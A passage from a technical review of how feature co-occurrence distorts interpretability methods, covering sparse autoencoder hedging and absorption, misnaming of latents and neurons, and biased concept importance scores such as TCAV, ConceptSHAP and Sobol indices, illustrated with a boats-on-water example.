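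A negative component is particularly hard to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains "minus Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together. Since most pairs of topics rarely appear together, a latent could contain many such components.

In the main experiment, an average of 11 out of 50 concepts were present, and SAEs with 50 latents used an average of 5, 11 or 18:

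| Average active latents | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 (too few) | correlated concepts mixed in every latent |
| 11 (correct) | every concept recovered |
| 18 (too many) | some latents mixed, many still correct |

At 5 active latents, the SAE with mixed directions had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. The wrong dictionary would therefore look better on charts of error against sparsity, which researchers commonly use to compare SAEs. In a simplified model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum when too few latents can be active, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

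Starting with too few active latents can leave an SAE with wrong directions even after the number is corrected. An SAE that began with 20 active latents and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct directions, but one that began with 2 and moved to 11 still had many wrong ones. It is therefore safer to start with too many active latents than too few.

For real language models, the correct number of active latents is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, which rises when latents contain the same extra concepts. In the main artificial dataset, this average was lowest at exactly 11 active latents. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents. Single concepts were also easiest to detect from a few latents when around 200 were active. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100 active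 latents.

That is decent evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, but 200 is not a precise optimum. The curve for one layer of Gemma-2-2b was nearly flat over a wide range. The right number may also differ between latents, and it depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used only 25 latents for the 50 concepts, the best average was about 7.6, and the latents still contained some of the concepts left out.

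### A larger artificial test

*SynthSAEBench*, the artificial model with 16,384 concepts introduced earlier, is closer to a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 of its concepts in hierarchies, such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", and added random correlations across all of them. Each input contains an average of 34 concepts. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models are probably also too narrow.

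When the experimenters made the correlations stronger, explained variance (the share of the variation in activations that an SAE reconstructs) rose for every type of SAE except Matryoshka SAEs, whose latents are nested in groups. They attribute the exception to latents that stopped firing. Detection got slightly worse as measured by F1, a score that falls when a latent fires without its feature present or fails to fire when the feature is present. The match between the decoder directions and the true ones showed no clear trend. Hedging would be expected to improve reconstruction and make detection slightly worse, as happened here.

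The correlations in this test were weak, so the small decline does not show that strong co-occurrence is harmless. Their typical strength, before the test selects which concepts are present, is about 0.05 in the standard version and below 0.1 even at the strongest setting. By comparison, boat and water have a correlation of 0.77. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hierarchies and overlapping directions mattered more.

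The best SAE detected the concepts with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear classifiers trained with labels. The SAEs that reconstructed the activations best scored poorly at detecting concepts and matching the true directions. These SAEs select latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over, and seem to use chance overlaps between directions to reduce the reconstruction error.

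### Sentences with controlled correlations

Mueller and colleagues got more encouraging results in experiments where science and positive sentiment coincided more and more often. Their 382,459 training sentences are labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and topic (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several methods on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2b and tested them on 1,007 sentences without built-in correlations.

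For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", the researchers found the latent whose activation correlated most strongly with it, then averaged these correlations. The test sentences were balanced, so a latent that mixed science with positive sentiment could not score well just because the two appeared together.

| Method | Labels for the concepts? | Correlation up to which the average score held steady |
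|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers | yes | 0.5 |
| SpADE, an SAE that measures distances to learned points | no | 0.5 |
| Sparse shift autoencoders, which use differences between inputs | no | 1.0 |

Linear classifiers still scored highest up to a correlation of 0.9, so a steady score doesn't mean that a method did best. Sparse shift autoencoders kept a steady average even at 1.0, when science and positive sentiment always coincided, but this doesn't prove that they separated the two. The average covers all four concepts, and most of those concepts' values were not part of the correlation.

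Further tests suggested that the SAEs' main weakness was splitting concepts rather than merging them. Most latents helped predict only one concept, but information about each concept was spread over many latents. Classifiers generally needed about ten latents to come close to their best performance.

### Steering changes several concepts

Good scores on these tests did not mean that an experimenter could change one concept without changing others. Mueller and colleagues took the best-matching latent for each concept value, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and ran the rest of the language model. They then used linear classifiers at the last layer to measure how every concept had changed.

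Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the other concepts. A value of 0.5 means that the unintended changes add up to twice the intended one. These are the averages with weak and strong correlations in the training sentences:

| Method | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2b, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2b, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
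| TopK SAE | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

All the averages are below 1, though some individual latents did much better. Selectivity did not consistently fall as the correlation increased, and it rose for the TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2b. Correlation in the SAE's training data therefore can't be the main reason for the side effects.

Mueller and colleagues also ruled out interactions between the latents as the explanation, because the effect of steering two latents at once almost exactly equaled the sum of their separate effects. Each latent influenced several concepts on its own. Choosing latents by their estimated effect on the output, instead of by how well they matched a concept, produced larger changes but slightly lower selectivity.

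Some of the side effects may come from the language model, whose later layers could link, for example, a scientific topic with a neutral tone. Steering at five times the highest activation may also contribute, because it is far outside the normal range. A change in several outputs is therefore not enough to show that a latent merges several concepts.

Examples of the generated text suggest that an SAE can merge concepts that always occur together. Mueller and colleagues used SAEs to steer Gemma-2-2b towards science as it continued a story beginning "Once upon a time". When the SAE had been trained on sentences in which science and positive sentiment were uncorrelated, the story was about a girl with a heart condition. When the two had always coincided in training, the girl was also "brave". This is only one example, but they report that steering with SAEs trained this way often changed several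 concepts in the text.

### Why the experiments disagree

Dictionary size probably explains much of the difference between these results and those on hedging. Mueller and colleagues' sentences vary in four labelled concepts with eleven possible values, as well as in vocabulary and sentence structure. Their TopK SAEs kept 128 latents active, about 2.4% of the dictionary for Pythia-70M and 0.6% for Gemma-2-2b, so the dictionaries must have had roughly 5,000 and 20,000 latents.

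With so many latents for so few concepts, there is little reason for an SAE to merge two concepts and plenty of room to split one. Mueller and colleagues observed this splitting. The toy SAEs in *Feature Hedging* also handled correlation well once they had a latent for each concept. Neither set of experiments shows that correlation alone makes an SAE merge concepts when it has enough latents and enough of them can be active at once.

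Ordinary text contains far more concepts, and even the SAEs with 65,536 latents showed some hedging. Frequent concepts are likely to get their own latents because leaving them out would cause a large error. This could explain why SAEs trained on ordinary text recovered positive sentiment and the topic of science about as well as SAEs trained on the generated sentences did, and recovered the past tense much better. A rare concept that co-occurs with a frequent one is at greater risk of not getting its own latent, since that latent would reduce the total error only slightly.

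This explanation is an inference from different experiments. Training much narrower SAEs on the same sentences would test it directly. If it is right, the narrower SAEs should start to merge science and positive sentiment at correlations well below 0.5.

### One concept split across a picture

In vision models, SAEs often make the opposite mistake and divide one concept among several latents. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) examined SAEs trained on image patches, the small squares into which many vision models divide a picture. The latent for a lawn might fire on some patches of grass, with gaps where other latents fire instead.

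Mencattini and colleagues trace the problem partly to the loss, which treats each patch separately. Shuffling a picture's patches together with their latent activations leaves the loss unchanged, so using the same latent across a whole lawn does nothing to lower it. But they also show that neighbouring patches are far from independent, since a patch's real neighbours predict its activations better than random patches from the same picture do.

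The SAE does not use a helpful form of co-occurrence here. Grass in one patch makes grass in the next patch more likely, which could help the SAE recognize both as the same concept.

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, describes each patch as the sum of a smooth part and a local part. The loss encourages neighbouring patches to have similar smooth parts, while the local parts represent edges and small objects. It recovered concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data. On activations from DINOv2, a widely used vision model, its latents matched concepts better with all four types of SAE tested.

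The method's reconstructions are less accurate, mostly in fine detail. The artificial data also give the method an advantage, since they contain the smooth and local parts that it assumes. And neighbouring patches don't always show the same concept. A small boat has water on every side, so strong smoothing could make the water latent activate on the boat unless the local part corrects it.

### Repairs and what they cost

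Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by training nested groups of latents. In one experiment in *Feature Hedging*, the SAE had to reconstruct the activations separately from its first 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 latents, and from all 32,768. The training loss is the sum of the losses for these groups. If the latent for New York belongs to a later group, a general latent in the first group can't stay inactive for New York, because the first group would then not represent the city at all.

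But the first group is a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. In the photographs where every boat is on water, if the first group had a single latent for water, that latent would contain 0.84 of **b**. Matryoshka SAEs still had the best latents in *SynthSAEBench*, measured by both detection and direction, although they reconstructed poorly. Absorption may have been a bigger problem there than hedging, since most of the concepts belonged to hierarchies.

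*Feature Hedging* proposes giving each group its own weight in the loss to balance the two errors, because hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts it. With one general concept and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group almost cancelled both errors. When the specific concepts appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs with the general one, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise still left slight hedging for the most common concept and slight absorption for the rarest.

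On Gemma-2-2b, the best results on several benchmarks came from giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. Chanin (2026) later found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, that two of the benchmarks in that experiment are unreliable. One is targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether switching off a few latents damages the detection of only one class. On artificial data, its standard score barely correlated with how well an SAE recovered the true directions.

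Spurious correlation removal should be especially relevant to co-occurrence because it trains a classifier on data in which two properties always coincide, such as profession and gender, then checks whether switching off latents removes the unwanted one. Yet at its standard setting, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. At the largest setting, scores on both benchmarks fell as training continued. *Feature Hedging* averaged over ten training runs for each weight, which reduces random noise but can't correct a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

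The evidence for weighting the groups therefore comes mainly from the toy model, the absorption scores and sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can detect a labelled concept. In Chanin's artificial data, sparse probing results matched the true quality of the SAEs much better.

Orthogonality penalties, as in OrtSAE, discourage latents from having similar directions. This helps when one latent is **w** and another is **w + b**, which have a cosine similarity of 0.71, because replacing **w + b** with **b** reduces the similarity to zero. But two perpendicular directions can both be mixtures, as with PCA. If a concept has no latent of its own, there may also be no pair of similar directions to penalize. And if the network represents two related concepts at an acute angle, forcing them apart makes the dictionary less accurate.

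Decomposability penalties, associated with MetaSAEs, use a second SAE to try to build each of the main SAE's directions from a few simpler ones. If the second SAE can build "boat on water" from "boat" and "water", the penalty discourages that direction. The main SAE then needs two active latents to represent a boat at sea, which uses more of its limit on active latents. The penalty could also remove a combination that the network represents as a unit, and it helps little if the dictionary lacks the simpler directions.

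Consistency penalties encourage related inputs to activate the same latents. Spatial-SAE applies one to neighbouring patches, but the idea can also apply across samples. The result then depends on which samples are compared. Two photographs of boats at sea share both boat and water, so a single latent that merges the two concepts fully satisfies the penalty. The penalty would favour a separate boat latent only if the samples shared the boat but differed in whether they showed water.

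### Missing concepts without correlation

SAEs can also fail when concepts are uncorrelated. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) generated activations from 3,200 independent concepts in a 100-dimensional space. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, with the average number active set to 20, the true number of active concepts, so neither size nor sparsity should have forced it to mix concepts.

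When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real data, three of four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance, mostly by representing the most common concepts well. When every concept was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

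This test was hard because it had 32 concepts for every dimension, so many of their directions overlapped. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, which used 50 perpendicular concepts, BatchTopK recovered every concept once the number of active latents was right. But the failures in this test mean that a wrong or missing latent is not, by itself, evidence of co-occurrence. To attribute an error to correlation, an experimenter needs a comparison in which only the correlation changes.

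Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' parts random. One version kept every decoder direction close to its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and were about as good at changing specific facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). An SAE can therefore produce latents that are easy to describe even when their directions stay close to random starting points, so a convincing description is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to one of the network's own concepts.

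## Naming a discovered pattern after the wrong concept

People can give a pattern the wrong name even when it represents exactly one concept, because the pictures they use to interpret it usually show other concepts too.

A discovered pattern can be named in three main ways. A person or a language model can describe what the pattern's strongest examples share. A program can match the pattern to the labels in probe data. If images and text share one vector space, a program can also pick the word whose vector is closest to the pattern's direction. CLIP provides such a space because its image network and text network were trained to give pictures and their captions similar vectors.

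### Naming water from pictures of boats

Suppose a latent responds only to water. It is active in 50 of the hundred photographs, and 40 of those show a boat. Someone who looks at five of the 50 at random will see a boat in all five 31% of the time, and may well call the latent "boat". A latent that responds only to boats is even easier to misname, since ten random examples of it will all show water 58% of the time. Looking at the strongest examples instead of a random sample helps only if they include pictures that show one concept without the other.

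Matching the latent to labels avoids this mistake if the right label exists. A common score is intersection over union, which divides the number of pictures that have both the pattern and the label by the number that have either. The water latent scores 1 for "water" and 40/52 = 0.77 for "boat", so "boat" is chosen only if the probe data have no label for water.

The name given to a merged direction can depend on an arbitrary threshold. Boats at sea activate **w + b** twice as strongly as empty lakes or boats on land. If the threshold is high, only the 40 pictures of boats at sea count as active, and "boat" scores higher than "water" (0.95 versus 0.80). If the threshold is low, all 52 pictures with either concept count, and "water" scores higher than "boat" (0.96 versus 0.81).

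The 12 pictures that contain only one of the concepts would settle the name:

| What the pattern represents | Boat at sea | Empty lake | Boat on a trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | active | active | silent |
| Boat | active | silent | active |
| Water and boat merged | strongly active | half as active | half as active |
| Only the combination | active | silent | silent |

A display of the images that activate a pattern most strongly leaves out the images that don't activate it, so naming the pattern correctly also requires seeing some of those.

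### Canoeing without a canoe

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) named latents without looking at any pictures. They trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on CLIP's image activations and named each latent after the closest of 20,000 common English words. They then trained classifiers that use only these named latents, a design they call DN-CBM.

One classifier misclassified a photograph of a lagoon as a natural lake. The top concept behind its decision was "canoeing", although nobody in the picture was canoeing. It also misclassified an indoor bus station as an airport terminal, and "plane" was among the top concepts although no plane was visible. Rao and colleagues suspect that CLIP or their own method had learned correlations between these concepts and scenes.

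The lagoon case has at least three possible explanations. The latent may represent calm water and have the wrong name. It may merge boats with water, in which case "canoeing" would be a natural closest word because it involves both. Or CLIP may encode canoeing whenever an image shows a suitable lake, in which case the name is right even though the picture contains no canoe.

A separate experiment suggests that a latent named "canoeing" responds to water. A classifier was trained on pictures in which every waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background, and "canoeing" was one of the five concepts it used for waterbirds. Keeping only the concepts that named birds raised accuracy on landbirds in front of water from 71.3% to 86.6%. But this also removed several other concepts, including "beach" and "forest", so it does not isolate the effect of "canoeing".

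When the classifier mistook a raceway for a car showroom, three of its top five concepts were named after car models ("chevelle", "corvette" and "mustang"). The picture did show a car, so these latents may have responded correctly to cars but received names that were too specific. Rao and colleagues suggest that the concepts may be correlated with the cars found in showrooms.

The choice of vocabulary can also change a latent's name from the correct concept to one that co-occurs with it. When the team removed "bridge" from the word list without changing the latents, two latents for bridges were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list gave the same latents more precise names.

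In a survey with 22 responses, people saw twelve strongly activating pictures for each latent and rated how well its name fit. They generally rated the names well, but this test has the same weakness as naming from examples. If all twelve pictures showed canoes on lakes, "canoeing" would get a high rating even if the latent responded only to the lakes.

### One neuron, two names

Names based on labels depend on the probe data. Ramaswamy and colleagues named the neurons of their scene classifier with Network Dissection. This method marks the regions of a picture where a neuron is most active and calculates their intersection over union with the region of each labelled concept. The neuron gets the label with the highest score if that score exceeds 0.04.

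The team did this once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that got a name from both collections, 60 got very different names. An earlier count in their supplementary material gives 69. The table shows some of these pairs of names, with scores in brackets. The last column is an interpretation of the scores, because the experiment did not test the causes.

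| Neuron | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | plant (0.07) | potted plant (0.14) | different label sets |
| 337 | water (0.07) | boat (0.11) | co-occurrence |
| 341 | sea (0.15) | boat (0.08) | co-occurrence and different label sets |
| 435 | runway (0.07) | airplane (0.19) | co-occurrence |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) | neither name may fit |

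Neuron 337 comes closest to the running example. On Pascal, "water" also passed the threshold, with a score of 0.05, but "boat" scored higher. On ADE20k, "boat" fell just short of the threshold at 0.03. The neuron may respond to scenes with boats on water, in which case its name depends on how much of the active region each fills. Pascal's pictures may focus more on objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, whereas those in ADE20k show whole rooms.

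For neuron 341, "sea" scored exactly zero on Pascal, probably because Pascal does not use that label. But Pascal does label water, and "boat" still scored higher than "water", so the missing label cannot be the whole explanation. Co-occurrence doesn't plausibly explain the neuron matched with both "pool table" and "horse", which rarely appear in the same picture. That neuron may respond to a shape or texture that neither collection labels.

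The count of very different names therefore doesn't measure how many errors co-occurrence caused. It includes pairs like "pool table" and "horse" but leaves out "runway" and "airplane", which the study treats as similar although they are different things that appear together.

The researchers also checked whether the neurons got conflicting names because they respond to several concepts. Only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above 0.04 for both names, so the researchers concluded that this was not the main reason. The check probably misses some cases, because the two collections use different words for some concepts. "Bus" always scored zero on ADE20k, where the corresponding label is "autobus", so the check could miss a neuron that responds to both cars and buses.

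### A boat direction learned without boats

Concept directions trained with labels have a name from the start, but the name can still be wrong. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this with 148 kinds of object and the image classifier ResNet50. For each kind, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it. They then collected 50 false positives, which are pictures the probe identified as containing the object when they did not. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negative pictures.

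In the running example, the false positives for "boat" might all be empty lakes. The second probe would learn to detect water, but it would still respond to 40 of the 42 boats.

The real second probes never trained on pictures labelled as containing the object, yet they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

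The overlap of 0.62 probably overstates how much the ordinary direction depends on co-occurring concepts. The first probe selects the pictures that train the second, so the two directions would tend to agree even if some of the first probe's mistakes were random. Selecting the false positives with a separately trained probe would reduce this effect. The false positives can also share features that belong to the concept itself. For "car" they showed roads and buildings, but for "dog" they showed other animals, and having animal features is part of being a dog. The accuracy of 74% is stronger evidence, because the test used separate pictures. It means that high accuracy cannot establish that a direction represents the concept it is named after.

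Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of alignment, meaning how well a direction captures its intended concept:

- Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after the experimenters replace the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones. For ordinary probes, it was 55.1%, down from 82.9% on the original pictures.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for a concept that comes from inside the object's outline. For ordinary probes, it was only 16%.
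- Augmentation robustness measures how little a direction responds to changes that should not matter, such as flipping the picture or replacing the background. If a change moves the activations by Δ**z**, the score is 1 − |**v** · Δ**z**| / ‖Δ**z**‖, averaged over pictures, where **v** is the concept direction with length one.

Probes trained to match object outlines fell only from 63.3% to 59.0% when the backgrounds changed. This suggests that unnatural-looking pictures were not the only cause of the ordinary probes' much larger drop. The outline-trained probes depended less on the background, but at 59.0% they were still poor at detecting the object.

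Augmentation robustness is the least informative of the three measures. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any change, so it would also score close to 1. None of the measures separates concepts that share pixels.

### Showing where a pattern is active

A pattern's name can be improved by showing the namer which part of each picture activates the pattern. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) gives GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, the pictures that most strongly activate each SAE latent, with masks of the active regions. The masks help when a class has a typical background. About 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, so a latent for turtle shells and one for sand could have nearly the same top pictures and differ mainly in their masks.

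The masks divide each picture into only 16 × 16 cells, so a small boat may share a cell with the surrounding water. They also cannot separate a zebra from its stripes, because any outline of the zebra includes the stripes.

*ConceptScope* also sorts latents by whether they matter for recognizing a class, without using the latents' names. It covers each latent's region of the image and measures how much CLIP's confidence in the class falls, then shows only that region and measures how much confidence remains. A turtle's shell should score high on both tests, and the beach should score low. But the result depends on CLIP's own associations. If CLIP partly recognizes sea turtles by the beach, covering the sand will lower its confidence and make the beach look essential.

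Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, warn that matching whole pictures with words can give a latent for licence plates the name "car", because plates appear on cars. Their method instead compares latents with words patch by patch, using a text similarity calculated for every patch of every probe picture. Patches that show bodywork without a plate then count against "car", because the latent is inactive there. This supplies some of the missing counterexamples without new photographs, but only when the two concepts occupy different patches. A patch's text similarity may also reflect its surroundings.

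### Choosing the names first

Language-anchored decomposition reverses the usual order. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, ask a language model for 25 short descriptions per class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP then scores how well each description fits each position in a picture, which the program marks with a small red circle. These scores form a matrix *S*. The method keeps *S* fixed and looks for non-negative concept directions *W* that minimize

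*½‖A − SWᵀ‖²*,

where *A* contains the classifier's activations at each position. Ordinary NMF would learn both matrices, whereas here each column of *W* has a name before the search begins.

The team tested the method on 500 ImageNet classes by removing the most important concepts and measuring how much the classifier's performance fell. The result was 0.902 (higher is better), but it fell to 0.507 when the program learned the scores instead of having them fixed with CLIP. The names therefore changed which directions the method found. FACE, which does not name its concepts, did slightly better at 0.939.

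The deletion test does not check whether the names are right. Suppose the list for "boat" includes "wooden hull" but nothing about water. If each of the hundred photographs counts as one position and the hull scores are perfect, the best direction for "wooden hull" is **b** + 0.95**w**, because 40 of the 42 boats are on water. Removing this direction could strongly affect a classifier that relies only on water, and the explanation would then wrongly list "wooden hull" as important. Adding "open water" to the list would reduce the problem, and so would using positions that show hull and sea separately. But CLIP still receives the whole picture around the red circle, so its score for "wooden hull" may also be high at positions that show only sea.

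Akash and colleagues argue that the classifier's activations, not CLIP, determine which concept names are kept, because descriptions that do not help reconstruct the activations get little weight. This can remove useless names, but it does not remove the name of a co-occurring concept, which helps reconstruct the activations because the concept appears in the same places as the correct one.

### Changing one attribute

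A more direct test changes the named concept and leaves the rest of the picture alone. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built two sets of synthetic image pairs, one of birds and one of everyday objects. The two images in each pair differ in a single attribute. The researchers matched latents to attributes using labelled pictures, then used their TAPAScore to measure whether the matched latents switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears.

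These pairs can separate concepts that share pixels. In one example, a bird's belly changes from solid to striped, so a latent for bellies should stay the same while a latent for stripes should switch on.

Klotz and colleagues found that larger SAE dictionaries matched the labels better but often responded less reliably when the attribute changed. The test covers only attributes that someone has annotated and can edit, and it relies on the edit changing nothing else.

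Even cleanly erasing an object from an image may not show whether a latent is named correctly. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that image networks may infer a concept from its surroundings after an experimenter has erased its pixels. If a "boat" latent stays active after the boat is erased from a harbour scene, the latent may actually represent water, or the network may still encode a boat because harbours usually contain one. Adding a boat to a scene without water would help distinguish these explanations, because a boat latent should activate there and a water latent should not.

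## Importance scores that credit the wrong concept

Even when a pattern represents a single concept and has the right name, an explanation can credit it with a decision it did not affect. Co-occurrence can distort three importance scores for discovered concepts, each for a different reason. TCAV moves the activations slightly along a concept direction. ConceptSHAP measures how well the concepts predict the right answers. CRAFT's Sobol indices vary the amounts of all the concepts at random.

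### The TCAV score

ACE, which finds concepts by clustering image segments, gives each cluster a TCAV score. For a concept direction **v** and a class *k*, TCAV first calculates how fast the network's score for the class rises as the activations *a* move along **v**:

*S(x) = ∇g_k(a) · **v***

The gradient *∇g_k(a)* lists how fast the class score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which *S(x)* is positive. A TCAV score of 100% means that a small step along **v** raises the class score for every one of those pictures.

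Now suppose a network's boat score equals the amount of **b**. A simple way to get a "water" direction is to subtract the average activations of pictures without water from the average activations of pictures with water. In the hundred photographs, the averages are **w** + 0.8**b** with water and 0.04**b** without it, so the difference is **w** + 0.76**b**. This vector has length 1.256, so moving one unit along it raises the boat score by 0.76/1.256 = 0.605. The increase is the same for every picture, so water gets a TCAV score of 100% even though water has no effect on the boat score.

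TCAV normally uses a trained linear classifier instead of a difference of averages. On these exact points, a classifier could separate the pictures by **w** alone and avoid the error, but real activations vary for many other reasons. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each direction, linear discriminant analysis (a common linear classifier) returns **w** + 0.36**b**. This direction is much better, but water still scores 100% because TCAV counts how often *S(x)* is positive and ignores its size.

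The usual significance test doesn't catch the error either. It compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained on random pictures. About half of the random vectors happen to lean towards **b**, so their average score is about 50%. Water vectors trained on different samples all lean towards **b**, so their scores are consistently high and water passes the test.

The choice of negative examples can even reverse the result. Suppose the positive examples are clean segments of water, as ACE might find, and the negative examples are whole photographs like the hundred. The difference of averages is then 0.5**w** − 0.42**b**, and water scores 0%, as if it counted against boats. Nicolson and colleagues found that this choice also mattered for a skin-cancer classifier. With random negatives, their vectors for medical concepts detected those concepts with 50–65% accuracy. Using pictures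 that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised this to 60–75%.

### Red and striped triangles

Nicolson and colleagues also produced a misleading TCAV score under controlled conditions. They trained networks on synthetic images to recognize striped triangles, among other classes. When all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. When triangles were the only shapes that could be red, "red" scored high too. Yet the network recognized all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so the researchers think it probably didn't use red.

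This is good but slightly indirect evidence. A network that required red would have missed striped triangles of other colours, but one that used red as weak extra evidence could still have classified them all correctly. Repainting the triangles and measuring the change in the class score would show whether red matters. The researchers also trained a separate network on each version of the images, so part of the overlap between "red" and "triangle" may come from how the second network encodes them.

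Some odd TCAV scores have causes other than co-occurrence. In the same study, "cross" appeared to have a positive influence on one class at one layer and a negative one at the next. Across the synthetic concepts and classes, the influence appeared positive at half the layers and negative at the other half in 5.5% of cases.

### Dividing credit with ConceptSHAP

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a few concepts with high TCAV scores may still explain very little of what a network does. They therefore start with a whole set of concepts and measure its completeness. A small added network turns the concept scores back into activations, and the rest of the original network turns these into answers. Completeness compares the resulting accuracy with that of the original network:

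*η = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)*

ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint reward. If there are *m* concepts, the credit for concept *i* is

*s_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(T ∪ {i}) − η(T) ]*,

where the sum runs over every set *T* of the other concepts. This is the average amount by which concept *i* raises completeness when the concepts are added one by one in every possible order.

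Suppose again that the boat score depends only on **b**, and that the network answers correctly on all the hundred photographs. If having no concepts counts as guessing, the completeness values are:

| Concept scores available | Best accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| Water | 88% | 0.76 |
| Boat | 100% | 1 |
| Water and boat | 100% | 1 |

Water adds 0.76 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 0.38. Boat adds 1 if it comes first and 0.24 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.62. Water gets more than a third of the credit even though it did not affect the decisions.

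The error arises because the added network can learn to produce boat activations whenever it receives a high water score, which gives the right answer on 88 photographs. Shapley values guarantee zero credit only to a concept that adds nothing to any set of other concepts, including the empty set. A concept that co-occurs with the right one nearly always adds something to the empty set. If boat and water always appeared together, each would get half the credit, whichever one the network used.

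ConceptSHAP hides some concept scores and fits the added network to real pictures, rather than varying the concepts independently. It therefore avoids testing the original network on artificial mixtures, such as a boat with its water removed, but the credit it gives each concept depends on how often the concepts occur together in those pictures.

In an experiment on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, a grass concept was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Yeh and colleagues note that all these animals appear in grassland. The completeness score would be high whether the original network relies on the grass or the grass only helps the added network predict the animal.

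Their experiment with film reviews allows a more direct comparison between credit and effect. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a network that classified reviews as positive or negative. The researchers then added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. Before this change, the average prediction was 0.516, where higher values are more positive.

| Concept | ConceptSHAP credit | Average prediction afterwards | Change |
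|---|---|---|---|
| Direct criticism of the film | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| Negative wording, such as "not" and "doesn't" | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| Discussion of the plot | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| Strong praise | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

Negative wording received the most credit, but adding it changed the predictions by little more than a third as much as adding direct criticism did. The researchers suggest that negative wording helps identify mildly negative reviews that direct criticism misses. This is plausible because ConceptSHAP gives a concept credit for information the others lack. For the same reason, high credit doesn't indicate how much the predictions would change if the concept changed.

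The main test with known concepts could not have revealed a problem with co-occurrence, because each of the 15 kinds of shape appeared in a picture independently, with a probability of 50%. Only five of the shapes mattered. People identified all five from the concepts found by the new method, and three from those found by ACE.

### Sobol indices

CRAFT does vary the concepts independently. It multiplies the amount of each concept in a picture by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score *Y*. The total Sobol index of concept *i* is

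*S_i = E[ Var(Y | every multiplier except M_i) ] / Var(Y)*.

The numerator is the average variance left in the score when all multipliers except *M_i* are fixed. An index of 0 means that changing the concept has no effect.

Because the multipliers are independent, a boat can keep 90% of its strength while the water around it keeps only 10%. If the directions are **w** for water and **b** for boat, and the boat score depends only on **b**, water gets an importance of 0 and boat gets 1, however often they occur together. This is a clear advantage over ConceptSHAP, but only if the factorization has found the right directions.

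When CRAFT searches only the 42 boat pictures, its "water" direction may contain up to as much boat as water. For a boat at sea, this would change the credit as follows, although the network still ignores water:

| Direction labelled "water" | Credit for water | Credit for boat |
|---|---|---|
| **w** | 0% | 100% |
| **w** + 0.5**b** | 50% | 50% |
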